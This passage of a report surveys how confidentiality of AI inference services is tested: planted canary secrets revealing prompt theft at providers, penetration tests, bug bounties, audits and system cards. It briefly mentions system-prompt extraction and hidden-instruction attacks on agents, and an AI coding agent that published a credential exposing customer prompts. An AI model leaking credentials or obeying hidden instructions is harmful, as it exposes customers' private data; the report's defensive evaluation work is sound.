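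In simulations with random delays of around half a second, the scores fell to between 0.85 and just under 1. The paper seems to list some of these scores or timings under the wrong models, since the model with the largest time saving should tolerate the most delay but doesn't. The range of scores is still consistent with the measured timings.

These experiments ran on the researchers' own machines, with four models small enough for a personal computer. The conversation flaw only arises if an operator has turned on an optional feature for saving conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach over the internet in July, but did not attack them, so the count doesn't show how many were vulnerable. The finding that no malformed model file got past the loader applies only to the kinds of file they tried. They reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

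### Two million prompts with single-use secrets

LLAnalyzer can search a machine's memory because the tester owns the machine. A customer of a commercial provider can't do that, but can send a secret that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which the security company Dragos put such secrets in about two million prompts.

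According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the fake secrets were server passwords, unique web addresses, references to private code repositories and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each went into one prompt, which Dragos sent to one provider between July and November 2026. Dragos controlled the accounts and servers the secrets belonged to, so when someone tried a key, the company could look up which prompt it came from and which provider had received it.

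The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had copied prompts from three providers, the first of them from mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos is almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' prompts.

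The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. No model can have leaked those, so the attackers must have copied them as they arrived. The breach was therefore an infrastructure failure, regardless of the quality of the models.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in, on a marketplace where sellers compete to run models cheaply. Some sellers offered the lowest prices and recorded their customers' prompts. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and one manually tried passwords found in two prompts. One of the stolen keys reached the marketplace through a different service, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. Under the two-question rule, this is disclosure by design because the servers did what the sellers had set them up to do.

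A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked as zero data retention or no data collection. This also happened when Dragos sent prompts through American companies that resell the lab's models.

### How the companies replied

The gateway OpenRouter passes requests to many of the providers that Dragos tested. OpenRouter said in its 22 November notice, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which gives access to one model at one provider. It took some of these steps only as a precaution. OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected, and said it would run similar tests continuously and check for providers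 that forward requests elsewhere.

By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. Dragos had not named the three providers it found breached either, so outsiders can't tell whether they are the same three.

Dragos's post also did not name the Chinese lab, but *MiniMax data exposure warning* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which Dragos identified it as MiniMax. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) describes an email in which OpenRouter warned users that a third party might have read their MiniMax prompts and the replies. The test links had been opened 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them.

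MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them. It acknowledged that some of the requests were zero-retention requests. The company said it had turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses. It also said that, apart from those visits, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached outsiders.

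This explanation fits the automatic visits, but it may not fit an episode that The Hacker News describes without naming the provider. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, and concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the prompt. A log of full web addresses would explain the post equally well, so the episode proves only that somebody kept the link, not the rest of the prompt.

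Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, took the more cautious view and advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. Customers can follow that advice without knowing which explanation is right.

Together AI, another hosting company, also disclosed a leak on 21 November. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for testing and stored them privately. An AI coding agent then published a credential that gave access to the store, and an intruder downloaded the samples, which included five of the planted secrets. Although an AI model caused this leak, it was not one of the three models that had answered the customers, so no test of those three could have revealed the problem. From the customers' side, the leak was a fault in how the company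 handled its files.

### What planted secrets can miss

Dragos could detect a theft only when somebody used the stolen data. A thief who searches prompts for business plans and ignores passwords would go undetected. If thieves copy 200 planted secrets and have a 1% chance of trying each one, the chance that none raises an alarm is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

How often a tester sends prompts also matters, because some of the thefts happened in short bursts. If an attacker copies traffic for one hour in a month and a tester sends one prompt a day at a random time, the tester has about a 4% chance of sending one during that hour. A tester who sends a prompt every ten minutes would send about six.

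A used secret also identifies the provider that first received the prompt, which may not be the company that leaked it. Dragos found that providers passed some requests on to others, and when it tried to trace about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems it could not identify. The rejected requests in the October breach were unusually informative because they had passed through few systems.

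An opened link is weaker evidence than a tried password because security software opens links automatically, as MiniMax says its own did. Someone who logs in with a stranger's password has clearly done more than scan for dangerous addresses.

There were therefore at least three breaches, and the providers where Dragos found nothing may not be safe. The method is also poorly suited to detecting accidents in which one customer sees another's data, because if Alice saw a key that Dragos had planted in her reply, she would more likely be puzzled than try to log in with it.

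### Penetration tests and bug bounties

In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its systems for a few days or weeks within agreed limits. A tester with two accounts can find a missing ownership check by trying to open one account's records from the other. This could have caught the Meta AI flaw before it reached the public, though a tester with only one account would have missed it.

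A clean report means only that testers found nothing within the agreed limits. These limits often forbid overloading the service, which protects customers but leaves out the conditions that triggered ChatGPT's fault in March 2023. They also usually exclude suppliers, since a company can't authorize an attack on somebody else's servers. The report describes the software only as it was that week, so it can't rule out faults introduced later.

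A bug bounty pays outsiders for the faults they report, and it has no end date. Bounties have found serious leaks, including the Meta AI flaw and the shared ChatGPT page that could read its visitors' chats. But a bounty never gives a passing result, because six months without a report could mean either that the service is sound or that skilled people were looking elsewhere.

Bounty rules also steer researchers towards certain failures. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it paid for security faults in its software but excluded the content of the model's replies, unless that content verifiably affected a service's security. A researcher who made ChatGPT recite a stranger's phone number from its training data would have had trouble claiming a reward. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, offered rewards for attacks that make an assistant send out a victim's private data, which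 covers many combined failures, and left offensive or unsafe replies to other reporting channels. Anthropic's separate bounty for model safety has paid for ways around its safeguards on subjects such as biological weapons, so its results don't measure confidentiality.

A company can reasonably argue for excluding model-level failures from its bug bounty, since engineers can fix a software fault and confirm the fix much more easily than they can change a model's behavior. But the company then has to look for those failures in some other way, and customers should not assume the bounty covers them.

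### Security certificates and attestations

Business customers often ask a provider for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor examines the controls a company has chosen to meet a set of criteria. One such control is reviewing who has access to customer data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether staff followed them over a period, usually several months, which the auditor typically checks by sampling records. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the company has an organised system for managing security risks.

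Both are evidence that a company takes ordinary precautions. A provider that never reviews access to its database might fail the audit, which might prompt it to close an exposure like DeepSeek's. But an auditor who confirms that two engineers approved every change has not checked whether the changes were correct. The server change that set off ChatGPT's fault could have received every approval and still caused the leak.

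A customer should also check which services the audit covered and whether it included confidentiality, since SOC 2 requires only security. Neither document measures how often a model discloses private text.

An attestation from a confidential computing system is stronger evidence than an audit of which software is running, but the software can still have a flaw. On 8 November 2026, an intruder broke into a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference, through a vulnerability in SGLang, the program that runs the models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, "including requests running in confidential mode". The company has since fixed the vulnerability.

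### System cards

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes tests of whether the model would reveal its system prompt or a secret phrase it had been told to protect. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes tests of whether hidden instructions could take control of the model while it used a computer. Google's report on Gemma 3 includes measurements of memorization.

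All of these tests examine only the model, which limits what a reader can conclude about a product. For example, the developer of GLM-5.3 could not have warned Cloudflare's customers in a model card, because the fault did not exist until Cloudflare set up its servers. Anyone can run an open model, so dozens of companies may receive the model with the same card and run it on servers nobody has tested.

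Developers also choose which tests to publish. If a card contains no extraction test, the developer may not have run one, or may have run one and left it out, so readers can't infer from its absence how much the model has memorized. Even a model with a published score of 99% is poorly protected against a user who can keep trying.

### The evaluations compared

The table lists the failures each evaluation can detect if the tester does it well. In practice, an evaluation may miss some of them.

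| Evaluation | Model-level failure | Infrastructure-level failure | Combined failure | Disclosure by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction test | Recital of training text | Nothing | Recital that a faulty filter lets through, if the test covers the whole product | Nothing |
| System prompt test | Recital of hidden instructions | Nothing | The same, if the test covers the whole product | Nothing |
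| Contextual privacy benchmark | Poor judgment about who may know a fact | Nothing | Obedience to hidden instructions, if the scenarios contain any | Nothing |
| Audit of cache sharing | Nothing | Shared caches that the provider meant to separate | Nothing | Caches shared on purpose |
| LLAnalyzer | Nothing | Missing checks, and prompts left in memory or on disk | Nothing | Timing leaks from shared caches |
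| Secrets planted at outside providers | Almost nothing | Theft of prompts, if the thief uses them | Almost nothing | Logging by resellers and ignored privacy settings |
| Penetration test | Disclosure by the model, if the limits allow it | Missing checks and exposed storage | Attacks through hidden instructions, if the limits allow them | Pages and links that are more public than users expect |
| Security certificate | Nothing | Missing or neglected procedures | Nothing | Overly broad access for staff |
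| Bug bounty | Often outside the rules | Whatever researchers find and report | Theft of data through hidden instructions, under some rules | Often outside the rules |
| System card | Failures in the tests that the developer published | Nothing | Obedience to hidden instructions, if the developer tested it | Nothing |

To cover all four classes, an operator needs at least one test that queries the model and one that inspects the servers. Testing the finished product from two accounts, with a different canary in each, comes closest to doing both. It can show that data has crossed between the accounts even if the tester doesn't know which component is at fault.

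### Does research attention match the incidents?

Researchers have studied some of these failures far more than others. Of the 1,322 papers that Mireshghallah and Li reviewed, 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data and 43.6% with direct leaks of chats. Only 2.0%, or about 26 papers in ten years, dealt with leaks through agents and the material they read. The other 6% or so dealt with models that infer or gather facts about people.

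The confirmed leaks of users' chats at OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI, DeepSeek, 302.ai and Cloudflare happened through caches, missing checks and open storage. Hidden instructions made the leaks in EchoLeak and in ChatGPT's containers possible, although those were demonstrated by researchers rather than criminals. No confirmed case involves a model that learned one user's chat in training and reproduced it for another user.

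Most of the papers in the 43.6% are about private learning and private inference, which are techniques for training or running a model without letting the provider read the data. The figure therefore doesn't show that researchers have given server faults almost as much attention as memorization. These techniques could protect users from a dishonest provider or from a thief who copies its traffic, but few commercial assistants use them, and they would not have helped Meta's engineers discover that they had forgotten to check who owned a prompt.

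The papers and the incidents are hard to compare directly because server leaks are easier to notice than memorized text. In a server leak, a stranger's chat titles appear on the screen or a scan finds an open database. A model could output someone's private message to a user who takes it for fiction and so doesn't report it. The incidents therefore understate memorization by an unknown amount.

Conferences also publish new ideas, and programmers have known for decades how to prevent missing permission checks, so the lack of papers about this fault doesn't mean that companies ignore it. The server incidents are a reason to do more testing of real services, like the testing that Dragos did and that OpenRouter now plans to do continuously.

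Mireshghallah and Li's criticism is strongest for leaks through agents. The 2.0% figure is low partly because their review begins in 2016, years before assistants could read email or send messages, and researchers have published many studies of agents since it ended. But agents now have access to mailboxes and bank details, and nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably ignore hidden instructions or judge what to tell a landlord. Until researchers solve these problems, better server engineering can only limit the damage.
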